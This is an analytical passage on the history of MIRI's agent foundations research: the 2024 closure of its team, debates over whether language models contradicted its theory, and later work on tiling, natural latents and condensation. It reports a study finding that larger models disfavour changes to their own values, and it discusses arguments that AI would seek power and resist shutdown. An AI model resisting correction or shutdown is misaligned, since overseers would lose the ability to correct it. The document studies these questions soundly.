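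Readers' objections mostly concerned MIRI's confidence. One had argued with MIRI since 2011 that it was too sure it could solve alignment quickly, and suspected that it was now too sure of the opposite. Another feared that MIRI would lose credibility on every other question if researchers made clear progress on alignment, or seemed to. A third thought MIRI had demoralised young people who might have solved the problem. Someone replied that people should do what they think will work, and not pretend to have hope in order to encourage others.

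### MIRI parts with its theorists

In the January statement, MIRI still promised to support research and even to expand its research team. Five months later, its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic as AI advanced about this type of work yielding significant results in the time available, and had turned to other priorities.

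Senior staff had considered giving the team a different research focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, with its own restricted funding. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, already had such an arrangement. The senior staff decided against both options without saying why. The newsletter praised the team's "stellar work" and thanked its members for trying to solve one of humanity's most important problems.

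A reader found the decision puzzling because MIRI was now campaigning for a halt to AI development, and the point of a halt is to use the extra time. He asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor research on problems it thought people had to solve eventually.

There is a good objection to MIRI's official explanation that it dropped agent foundations because the work was too slow. If that were the only reason, the work would have become valuable again if MIRI's new campaign for a halt to AI development succeeded. MIRI may have thought a halt was too unlikely to plan around. Soares and Yudkowsky also wanted more intelligent people to do the research, and a group that lobbies governments may be an awkward place for mathematicians to work.

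Bensinger's answer suggests another reason. MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, he wrote, and was open to projects that would be valuable with or without a halt. But its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it themselves. Unlike the statements of 2021 and 2022, his comment singles out one approach, and it is the closest MIRI came to saying publicly that agent foundations itself was a poor bet. Still, Bensinger did not mention any flaw in the theory, and he thought it was good on balance that the research existed. He was also writing a year and a half after ChatGPT, so his comment does not show that MIRI's leaders had reached this judgment before the prosaic turn.

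People who knew the team disagreed about whether its departure was a loss. One had drafted an open letter against it, arguing that theory might become very useful if AI systems could one day help with it. After talking to the researchers, he decided they would be better off working independently, raising money and setting their own agenda, than staying in an organisation that had no hope for their work. He was helping them look for a sponsor, but they had not yet agreed on a leader or a common agenda. Another commenter saw no need for a common agenda and preferred an umbrella organisation where each person could follow a separate idea. Researchers who shared a mature paradigm would have found it easier to settle this question, but these researchers had just lost their employer and may have had more urgent concerns.

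By one later account, a MIRI employee considered the agent foundations team a clear success. That view is compatible with closing the team, since a team can produce good theory too slowly to affect the outcome. It would be harder to reconcile with a crisis, in which the people around a theory come to doubt even its earlier successes. But the opinion comes from someone at the team's former employer, and it carries less weight than a detailed review of the work would. A reader had asked MIRI for such a review in a comment on the June newsletter.

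MIRI (2024) confirmed in its end-of-year update that communications and policy still came first. In a reply to a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2024, a member of its communications team said that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". Its research now included a Technical Governance Team, which Thiergart and Peter Barnett had started to study how governments could regulate and monitor AI. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for an international ban on building superintelligent AI. Later that year, in a discussion of its fundraiser, MIRI (2025) told potential donors that it again planned to try work unlike anything it had done before, and cited the book as evidence that it could succeed outside its old field.

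## Whether language models contradicted the theory

MIRI's leaders lost hope in alignment research without pointing to any result that contradicted their theory. Some of their critics argued that language models did contradict it, because the most capable AI systems did not behave like the goal-driven agents MIRI had written about, and because human values had proved easier to get into a usable form than MIRI expected. Others found a gap in the standard argument that advanced AI would become goal-driven in this way.

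For any of these to be an anomaly in Kuhn's sense, the theory must have led its researchers to expect something else. That is hard to establish because MIRI held both the mathematics of agent foundations and a wider argument about why advanced AI would be dangerous, which Yudkowsky had begun to make years before the agenda. A failed prediction from the wider argument could embarrass MIRI without disproving any of the theorems.

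### Capable systems without obvious goals

The developers of GPT-3 used gradient descent to train a neural network to predict the next piece of a text, without giving it a utility function. There is little sign that agent foundations researchers had predicted that the first capable AI would come from a design like theirs, which GPT-3 would have seriously undermined. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant guesses that the fastest route to AGI is "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and contrasts this with what people would build if they thought about safety from the beginning.

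Language models showed that prediction alone could go surprisingly far. In a debate with Ngo that MIRI published in late 2021, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for a rival view he associated with Dario Amodei, who had made something like an advance prediction of it. He still did not believe that people could reach human-level performance just by enlarging the same design. His concession, made before ChatGPT, was about how people might build AI, which none of MIRI's theorems addressed.

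In September 2022, a writer known as janus, at the AI safety company Conjecture, raised a more theoretical challenge. Janus thought GPT fit none of the three kinds into which earlier writers had mostly sorted hypothetical AI systems. *Janus Simulators*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog, explains that an "agent" pursues a goal without further instructions, a "genie" carries out an order and waits for the next one, and an "oracle" answers questions.

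Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022) likens GPT to a law of physics. The same physical laws govern a falling rock and a woman running for a bus. She has a goal, but the laws do not. Similarly, GPT can finish a half-written recipe or continue a speech by a scheming politician, and the politician in the text has goals. Janus called the model a *simulator* and the characters it produces *simulacra*. On this account, one can't infer the model's goals from those of its characters, and it may have none. The account assumes that training produced a system that only predicts, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that training reliably produces what it rewards.

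The simulator account fits MIRI's mathematics surprisingly well. Solomonoff's ideal reasoner also just predicts, and it acquires goals only when Hutter adds actions and rewards to make AIXI. A text predictor therefore resembles Solomonoff's reasoner more than AIXI, the other of the field's two best-known ideals. Janus also wrote that recent progress had made "deconfusion" about such systems more pressing, and "deconfusion" was MIRI's word for what theorists should be doing.

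The usual answer to the simulator account is that it describes only an early stage of training. Developers then train their models to follow instructions and complete tasks, and a system that plans towards a result will tend to score better on tasks. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* connects the account with a theory from neuroscience, in which the brain tries to reduce the errors in its predictions, either by revising them or by acting to make them come true. Someone who expects to be at the station by nine, for example, can revise the expectation or leave the house on time. A model can only revise its predictions until its output starts to affect what it later observes, at which point it can also make them come true.

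This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the theory harder to test. If every model without clear goals is at an early stage, no such model can count as evidence against the expectation that capable systems become agents. That expectation needs other support, and for about fifteen years people in AI safety had supported it with an economic argument.

### The coherence arguments

Suppose an agent prefers cocoa to tea, coffee to cocoa, and tea to coffee, and will pay $1 for any swap it likes. Starting with tea, it pays $1 for cocoa, $1 for coffee, and $1 to get its tea back. It now has what it started with and $3 less, and someone can repeat the same trades with it. Philosophers call this a money pump.

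People in AI safety built a larger argument on examples of this kind:

1. There are theorems showing that an agent risks needless losses unless one can describe it as maximising expected utility.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI will not accept needless losses.
3. It will therefore behave like a maximiser of expected utility.

They usually added that such an agent would seek power and resist being shut down. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, traced the first claim to a 2007 paper by Omohundro and argued that it is false. The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gives four conditions under which an agent's preferences amount to maximising expected utility. They must be complete and transitive, and they must also meet two conditions on gambles, called independence and continuity. The theorem does not mention losses. Thornley went through the other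 theorems that people had cited and found that each fell short somewhere:

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that meet certain conditions amount to maximising expected utility | No link between breaking a condition and losing anything |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability can be led into bets that lose for certain | Restricts beliefs, not preferences |
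| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | Restricts beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy beats maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | Assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

Most of Thornley's case rests on completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, since an indifferent person would prefer the egg once it came with a dollar. An agent with preferential gaps violates completeness, so it does not maximise expected utility.

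There is also a money pump for gaps. The agent starts with the egg and $1 and swaps them for the album, which it does not consider worse. It then swaps the album for the egg alone, which it also does not consider worse, and ends up $1 poorer.

But the agent's preferences don't force it to make both swaps. It can follow the rule of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and $1, it then refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley showed that this rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. Such an agent enters a series of trades only if at least one result is no worse than what it gives up. If the rule forbade one of two results and the agent liked the permitted one even less, both would be worse than what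 it gave up, so it would never have entered.

Under this rule, however, the agent will refuse the egg after the first swap for as long as it remembers the trade, so it acts as if it ranked the album above the egg. An agent with a long history of trades might look as if it had fairly complete preferences. Real agents also can't foresee every offer, but Thornley replies that losses from ignorance do not show a defect in anyone's preferences.

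The replies were partly about wording. One commenter, who had published a similar criticism earlier, offered a small theorem showing that if an agent puts a price on every switch between possible worlds and nobody can pump it for money, its preferences cannot be circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that ruling out circular preferences is much weaker than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. They agreed on the mathematics, but the commenter still thought it unfair to call the older claims an error, because nobody lists every assumption when describing a theorem in English. He also thought that one can't argue for danger from AI using coherence theorems without separate reasons to expect AI to have goals.

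Others defended a weaker conclusion. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had already argued that coherence arguments describe a pressure on AI systems toward such behavior, even if they prove nothing about where the systems end up. John Wentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, proved a result for a very simple world, where the current state and the agent's action completely determine the next state and the agent's values concern only the state at some final time. Such a result can clarify what coherence theorems do, but it falls far short of a prediction about language models.

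This dispute is limited evidence of a crisis. The gap was in an argument from economics that MIRI used to explain why agents were the right thing to study, and it surprised no one. The criticism also predates ChatGPT. LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments*, a list of posts, includes one by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah that is about four years older than Thornley's. The criticism did not noticeably shake the theorists, much as Leibniz's objection to absolute space did not shake physicists. Thornley himself went on to develop more theory of the same kind, using preferential gaps in his design for an agent that does not resist shutdown.

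### Measuring the preferences of language models

People can also test whether capable systems come to resemble expected-utility maximisers. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they preferred. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, to reduce the effect of an option's position.

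They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. Each event *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( [ μ(*x*) − μ(*y*) ] / √( σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*) ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* averages 1, *y* averages 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time. The better such utilities predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

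Coherence rose with the models' size and general ability. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle like the one with tea, coffee and cocoa. If coin tosses decided each preference, 25% of triples would form a circle. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, even when they had to work out the odds themselves, as with an election. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time.

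One result bears directly on the shutdown problem. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two events had reversed, and measured how much the model liked those futures. Larger models tended to dislike big reversals more than smaller ones did. Omohundro had predicted in 2008 that goal-directed systems would protect their goals, so if the finding holds up, it supports the older theory. But the models only rated descriptions, and the researchers noted that this did not show models actively resisting changes to their values.

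These numbers warrant caution, partly because a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't express a preferential gap. The researchers took more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a decisive answer to a single comparison could reflect either a slight preference or an arbitrary habit of choosing one option. Thornley's test would add a small bonus to one option and check whether the choice changes.

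The answers may also depend on how the question is asked. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but added that it may deny any such ranking if asked directly. They took this to mean that their method had uncovered hidden values. It could equally mean that the model's preferences change with the form of the question, a kind of incoherence that the method misses. Different models' utilities also grew more alike with scale, probably because developers train them on much the same text, so some of the order in their preferences may come from that text.

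In one respect the larger models moved away from the ideal. When offered $1,000 now or another sum after up to 60 months, they increasingly discounted the future along a hyperbolic curve, as people do. Suppose an agent divides the value of any payment by one plus the number of months it has to wait. It prefers $100 today to $150 next month, because the later payment is worth only $75 to it now. If both payments are a year further off, they are worth about $7.70 and $10.70, and it prefers the $150. It will therefore change its mind as time passes, which an ideally consistent agent would not do. This part of the study also left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

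The study still counts against the view that language models simply contradicted the theory of ideal agents. On most of its measures, the more capable models looked more like expected-utility maximisers, which is roughly the direction supporters of the coherence arguments expected. It can't show that the trend will continue, and all the models date from early 2025 or before.

### The dispute over human values

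In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI more hopeful. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to be ignorant of human values. His argument was more specific:

1. MIRI thought it would be hard to produce an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does.
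2. MIRI also thought it would be hard to make an AI care about maximising that function.
3. People can now ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good or bad, and its answers are nearly as reliable as an average person's.
4. The first problem is therefore easier than MIRI thought, and alignment as a whole is probably somewhat easier too.

He found support in MIRI's older writing. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device that brings about whatever its user specifies. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from its centre, and the building explodes and throws her out. Adding a button for regretted wishes does not help, because the device makes it very unlikely that anyone will press it, which it can do by dropping a flaming beam on the user. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to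 fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread him, and that he had never doubted a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of. In his argument, the complexity of human values mattered because all of it had to be put into the machine's preferences, which a good predictive model does not do. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might need them, but rough bearings were never the obstacle to building one.

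The documents support each side on a different point. The 2017 edition of the agent foundations agenda, which Barnett quotes, states that it is "not sufficient" to build a system clever enough to work out what its operators intend. It supports this with the same comparison between evolution and birth control that Soares used in 2018. MIRI had therefore published its answer to Barnett six years before he wrote. The agenda also proposed that machines should learn values from examples, as they learn to recognise cats, because nobody could write the values down. GPT-4's success at learning from examples is therefore little evidence against that proposal.

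But MIRI had also expected the first problem to be difficult. In one version of the abstract of *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor", which matches Barnett's reading. In another version, which Soares cited in his defence, he warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions might still not act on them. He had also written that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

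The two sides disagreed about how much a good judge of outcomes would help solve alignment. A defender of MIRI remarked that a programmer could always have made a machine phone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody thought this solved alignment. Someone answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the system and follow its reasoning at every step. Soares thought that the hard part was finding concepts that stay good when a very powerful system pursues them as far as it can, and that ordinary moral questions do not test this. He predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1990, if asked what superintelligent machines should do, would not invent the indirect proposals that alignment researchers later came up with.

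A year later, Barnett admitted that he had worded his post carelessly and restated the point in terms of behaviour. Around 2015, he wrote, many people on LessWrong expected a general AI to pursue a stated goal too literally, with disastrous results. Language models usually do what their users mean. This version is stronger, because MIRI can't answer it just by distinguishing between knowing what people want and caring about it. But one sceptic who asked ChatGPT for an unrhymed poem every week for about a year reported that it kept rhyming, although an older and much weaker model managed without difficulty. Further training had apparently given ChatGPT a tendency that nobody wanted. And MIRI's fear concerned systems far more powerful than any that Barnett could observe.

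### What the theory had ruled out

The best candidate for an anomaly is AI's early fluency in language, which contradicted what MIRI's leaders had expected. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues in MIRI's leadership conceded that neither of them had predicted AI would reach the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general, which he called "an update to some of our models of AI". A reader of Barnett's post recalled that many people had already changed their minds after GPT-3, in 2020. Together with Yudkowsky's remark to Ngo, this means some recognition of the anomaly came before the prosaic turn on the narrow dating, but well after it on the broad one.

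The forecast about the order in which abilities would appear did not come from the mathematics. A language model can contradict a theorem only by meeting its assumptions and then behaving differently from what it predicts, and none of these models did. The Löbian obstacle concerns agents that act only on proofs, which GPT-3 does not do. Value learning was on the agenda as an open problem, and no theorem about it ruled out GPT-4.

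The models did challenge the belief that a theory of ideal agents would help people understand the systems they actually build, which Ngo had questioned as "realism about rationality". Open Philanthropy's advisors had doubted this in 2016, when highly capable language models were still hypothetical, but by 2023 anyone could use one. The doubt about relevance became much harder to set aside once there were systems to apply the theory to, much as the weight gain of roasted metals began to trouble chemists only when the science around it changed. But Mazeika and colleagues' results suggest that such systems may come closer to the ideal as they improve, so even the dispute over relevance was still about evidence.

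## Theoretical work after MIRI closed its team in 2024

Language models gave people new reasons to doubt the relevance of agent foundations, but the theorists kept working on it after MIRI parted with them in June 2024. They should have had little to add if the programme was exhausted by then, whereas results should have kept appearing wherever theorists could find time to work if machine learning had only displaced it.

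This test is limited because continued work does not rule out an earlier crisis. Priestley went on defending phlogiston long after most chemists had accepted Lavoisier's theory. The theorists who carried on are also those who kept some faith in the subject, and anyone who lost it has probably stopped publishing. A lack of new papers would have been just as hard to interpret, since people without salaries publish less. It is more useful to ask whether the new papers build on the old results, make progress on the old puzzles, and convince anyone besides their authors.

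### Demski's research on trust

By August 2024 Demski had been unemployed for over a month. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him not to change direction, and in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* he named tiling as his main programme. He described tiling more broadly than Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had in 2013, as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. This includes when people can justifiably trust an AI system, which is a version of the alignment problem.

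That November, in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), he added the reverse case, in which an AI system trusts people. Such a system has no reason to interfere when they try to modify it, so a theorem about trust might also help with the shutdown problem. The 2014 agenda had listed corrigibility and trust in successors separately.

One theorem in *Understanding Trust*, a 2025 paper by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, comes closer to real trust than the two described earlier. The agent knows it will later choose whatever its decision rule ranks highest, but not what that will be. Under several assumptions, it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. One is that it already knows, or overestimates, how good its later choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

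They would like to use logical induction to avoid such assumptions, but it does not fit easily with updateless decision theory. An updateless agent relies on the beliefs it started with, and a logical inductor's first beliefs can be almost anything because it has not yet done much computation.

They use a game to explain what they want instead. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

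Now suppose the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers what the agent would do after those particular tosses, a good updateless agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay.

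Demski and his co-authors want an agent to be equally flexible about what it learns by thinking, so that its poor early beliefs do less damage. But they don't yet know what counts as an "observation" when an agent learns something without looking at the world. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished modification of logical induction partly answers this. Demski and his co-authors conjecture that a few more conditions would yield a better tiling theorem, though one "still woefully unrealistic". LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* lists other posts on how an updateless agent could learn, including one that Demski published four days after announcing that he had left MIRI.

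According to Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), his next paper began when Garrabrant suggested, at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University, improving the theorems by letting instances of the agent communicate. In the earlier paper, only special actions could change the agent, and they always worked, whereas in the new one every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski calls this an incremental improvement in *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026).

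Other people have joined the work on tiling. *Tiling Without Omniscience* replaces the assumption about chess moves with a weaker one, which allows errors that average out to zero as the agent learns. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) returns to agents that act on proofs. Its author notes that someone made the same point on LessWrong thirteen years earlier, and asks readers for references. The field was not organised well enough to make the earlier work easy to find.

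This looks like Kuhn's puzzle-solving on a very small scale. Someone proves a theorem and names its worst assumption, and another person weakens that assumption. Demski also uses logical induction as a tool. In 2026 he was a research scientist at AFFINE and a mentor at MATS, a programme for people entering AI safety research. The MATS page *Abram Demski* describes a project in which one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents AI progress, and researchers ask when one should trust the other. Researchers in an exhausted research programme would be unlikely to find new uses for a ten-year-old theorem. But most of these papers have Demski as an author or start from one of his theorems, so they show little about whether anyone else has been persuaded.

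### Natural latents

A second group of theorists studies concepts. Someone who wants an AI system to protect forests has to hope that the system has a concept corresponding to "forest". It may not, since two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal parts. Yet babies learn words from a handful of examples, and different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations.

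In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when such agreement is certain. A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that is not itself observed directly. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different latents. Alice can be sure that her latent, Λ, can be calculated from Bob's, whatever his is, if Λ meets two conditions.

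- **Mediation:** Λ accounts for everything the two observations have in common. Once its value is known, they are independent:

 P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

- **Redundancy:** either observation is enough to work out Λ. There are functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ such that

 Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions *natural*. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Any moderately large portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of widely separated portions are independent.

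For a smaller example, suppose a coin toss decides whether two dice are both red or both blue. Someone puts each die in its own closed box and shakes the boxes. *X*₁ is the colour and number of the die in the first box, and *X*₂ is the colour and number of the die in the second.

| Possible latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Yes | Yes |
| Colour and the first box's number | Yes | No |
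| The first box's number | No | No |

Only the colour passes both tests. The first box's number fails redundancy because nothing in the second box reveals it.

The main theorem states that Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent is natural, provided that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation. In the example, the proof is short:

1. Suppose Alice uses the colour, and take any value of Bob's latent. Given that value, the contents of the two boxes are independent.
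2. The colour in the first box and the colour in the second are therefore independent too. But they are always the same.
3. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither of them varies. The value of Bob's latent therefore settles the colour.
4. Conversely, suppose Alice uses the colour and the first box's number. Bob could use the entire contents of the second box as his latent, which also satisfies mediation. He then has no information about the first box's number, so Alice has no guarantee.

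The same argument works for any pair of observations. Bob can use either observation as his latent, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from each.

Real concepts meet the conditions only roughly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version of the theorem. For example, Carol has a coin that could have any bias. She tosses it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. Given the bias, the two batches are independent. The second batch nearly always shows which side was more common in the first, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. The theorem implies that someone who knows only the bias can name the more common side with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty on average. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

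The theorem makes the demanding assumption that Alice and Bob already predict the same things and divide the world into the same two observations. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent, even an approximate one. Where one exists, the theorem guarantees only that a translation is possible, so Alice and Bob still have to find out which words refer to which latents. Wentworth and Lorell call their conditions a "first step".

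### Condensation

Eisenstat, one of MIRI's former theorists, published a related theory of concepts in 2025. Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains it using the example of an information desk. Guests ask one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little as possible. Answering questions about fluid mechanics and about animal populations requires differential equations in both cases, so the material on differential equations belongs in a shared notebook with both tags.

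The two boxes can serve as an example here as well. Recording a colour takes 1 bit and recording a die's number takes about 2.58. The clerk then has to fetch this many bits:

| Notebooks | Question about one box | Questions about both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| One for each box | 3.58 | 7.17 |
| One for the colour and one for each number | 3.58 | 6.17 |

With one notebook for each box, the clerk fetches the colour twice. The last arrangement is the best possible for every set of questions, because the clerk always fetches exactly as much information as the answers contain. Eisenstat calls this a *perfect condensation*. He proved that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same material approximately correspond, so two people who organise their knowledge well enough can translate between their concepts.

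In this example the shared notebook contains the natural latent. Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang showed more generally that anyone with a natural latent can build a condensation from it, and that Wentworth and Lorell's result about agreement is a special case of Eisenstat's. Their post, *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026), also explains what the more general theory adds, using the example of 36 points on a plane that form four clusters in two groups. A single latent would lump all this structure together, whereas a condensation can have one latent for each cluster's centre and others for the centres of the groups. But the guarantee is weaker, because a latent in one model may not match its counterpart exactly unless one also takes into account the more general latents above it.

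Eisenstat told Demski that he found Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests there is a single correct way to represent the world. He wanted to explain what different agents have in common without assuming that such a way exists. Demski pointed out that Eisenstat's mathematics does not reflect this preference, since it also gives conditions under which there is essentially one correct set of latents.

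Demski was enthusiastic but saw serious limits. Some material has no perfect condensation, even approximately. The theory accounts for the effort of fetching information but not of thinking about it, and he found the system of tags artificial. A reader of his review complained that mathematical theories of alignment are usually too general to make progress on, need questionable assumptions to prove anything, and leave out something crucial, such as the amount of computation required. The reader admitted being bad at maths, but Demski had already conceded the point about computation.

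In *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), Eisenstat looks for conditions loose enough to hold in interesting cases and strict enough to force two models to agree. One set of conditions works for a collection of dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the sum of a few rolls and every die contributes to many sums, but he wants examples that are "a bit less artificial". He also acknowledges that he has defined these conditions differently in different places and made some arbitrary choices.

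Even a picture of a tree is a difficult case for his conditions. A model might have one latent for the tree's overall shape and another for the shape of a branch. The conditions require that one can work out the overall shape without looking at the branch, which is reasonable for a twig but not for a branch nearly as large as the tree.

### How much of the old list is left

Only the work on trust directly continues an old puzzle, and it has made modest progress. Demski and his co-authors proved positive results for agents that use probabilities, where Armstrong had only suggested in 2013 that such results might be possible. None of this provides the missing theory of logical counterfactuals, and nobody has used it to design an agent that accepts being switched off.

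Natural latents and condensation come from a different part of the 2014 agenda, the part about how a machine should model the world and learn what people value. They address a question that must be answered before anyone can state a goal for a machine whose concepts may change. Demski hopes they will lead back to the old list. In January 2026 he wrote that theorists might soon be able to define agency, alignment and corrigibility in a way that still holds when a machine's concepts change, and he credited Eisenstat's theory for most of this hope. He had not yet produced such definitions, so for now the new puzzles have replaced some of the old ones without solving them.

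The two groups share many methods, including the use of probability theory and the search for theorems that still hold under approximation, and they read one another's work. In *Elementary Condensation* (2026), another researcher describes being drawn in by a claim so clean that he assumed he had misread it. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian programme, which has also continued, relies on a quite different theory of learning.

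They differ more on what counts as success. Researchers can judge a tiling theorem by how believable its assumptions are. Demski's test for condensation is to work through examples and check whether the best latents are the ones that seem meaningful, which leaves much of the judgment to intuition.

### Prediction or clarity

In a dialogue about what a paradigm for agent foundations would look like, Alex Altair, who works in the field, and a collaborator named Elizabeth compared the field with chaos theory. Altair answered "Oh, no" when she asked whether agent foundations was yet reducing anyone's confusion.

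This answer is striking because MIRI had made reducing confusion the purpose of its research. It seems a little harsh on logical induction, which gave Demski a definition he could work with. But Altair was describing what a paradigm would require, and his standard was high.

Altair expects agent foundations to get its paradigm when someone publishes a framework and readers agree that it is right, as happened with the definition of computation. In the early twentieth century, mathematicians broadly agreed on which calculations a person could carry out by following a procedure, but they had no definition. They proposed several before Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that most of them found convincing. Within a few years they had proved that the other definitions either matched his or covered only some of the same calculations. Altair thinks this work helped people build better computers,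 although nobody was trying to predict an experiment.

Elizabeth saw a paradigm as one solution to problems previously considered unrelated. Plate tectonics explained both mountains and the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor, and geologists could use what they knew about one to predict the other. When she asked whether clarity was useful without prediction, Altair said it often speeds up research, but conceded that people can feel less confused while their beliefs make no sense.

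Readers of a LessWrong post, *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, had a similar disagreement. One thought researchers should ask whether they are getting closer to understanding what is happening, and by that standard counted Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the broader project behind natural latents, as progress. Another replied that a group can agree much more easily that something doesn't work than on what it is, and that when someone makes it work, even people who dislike that person's ideas have to concede. This reader accepted that Turing's definition had succeeded by making everyone less confused, but thought such cases were rare.

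The second reader's view fits Kuhn's history of electricity better, since Franklin won over his rivals by explaining a device they had all seen. It would also explain why agent foundations has persuaded so few outsiders. A clearer concept mainly impresses people who already shared the confusion it resolves, and many machine-learning researchers never felt they needed a theory of ideal agents.

In Turing's case, definitions that looked quite different also turned out to agree, which was evidence beyond a feeling of clarity. Gillen and Chiang's proof is a small result of this kind. It is weaker evidence because Eisenstat knew of Wentworth's work and noted that their aims were similar.

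According to a LessWrong post that was online by June 2024 and recounts a conversation from memory, Wentworth said that alignment had no good paradigm and that his own theory of natural abstraction was not one either, though it might lead to something better. Asked how many paradigms away the right one was, he guessed "maybe 3". Another alignment researcher has compared alignment to reaching the moon starting from the technology of ancient Greece, with most agent foundations research resembling the mathematics that eventually led to calculus, which would be very useful for the journey but took an extremely long time to develop.

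Altair and Wentworth both describe a paradigm as something the field has yet to reach. If they had seen an earlier paradigm collapse, they would probably discuss what was wrong with it. But their remarks are weak evidence about 2016, when MIRI was announcing breakthroughs and its theorists may have felt much closer to a paradigm than they do now.

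## Whether theorists left because of failure or funding

Agent foundations shrank through the decisions of three groups. MIRI's leaders decided what to sponsor, its researchers decided whether to stay in the field, and newcomers to alignment decided what to work on. These were separate decisions, so neither the leaders' pessimism nor the theorists' uncertain funding is enough to explain why the field shrank. Lack of money had little to do with the leaders' decision to part with the theorists in June 2024, but it made life harder for the theorists afterwards, some of whom carried on with agent foundations without knowing who would pay them. Its effect on newcomers is the hardest to measure.

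### MIRI's accounts

Open Philanthropy doubted the value of agent foundations in 2016, yet its support for MIRI grew over the next four years. It first gave $500,000, then $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017), and in 2019 it recommended another $2,652,500 over two years, which Good Ventures lists among its grants. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money.

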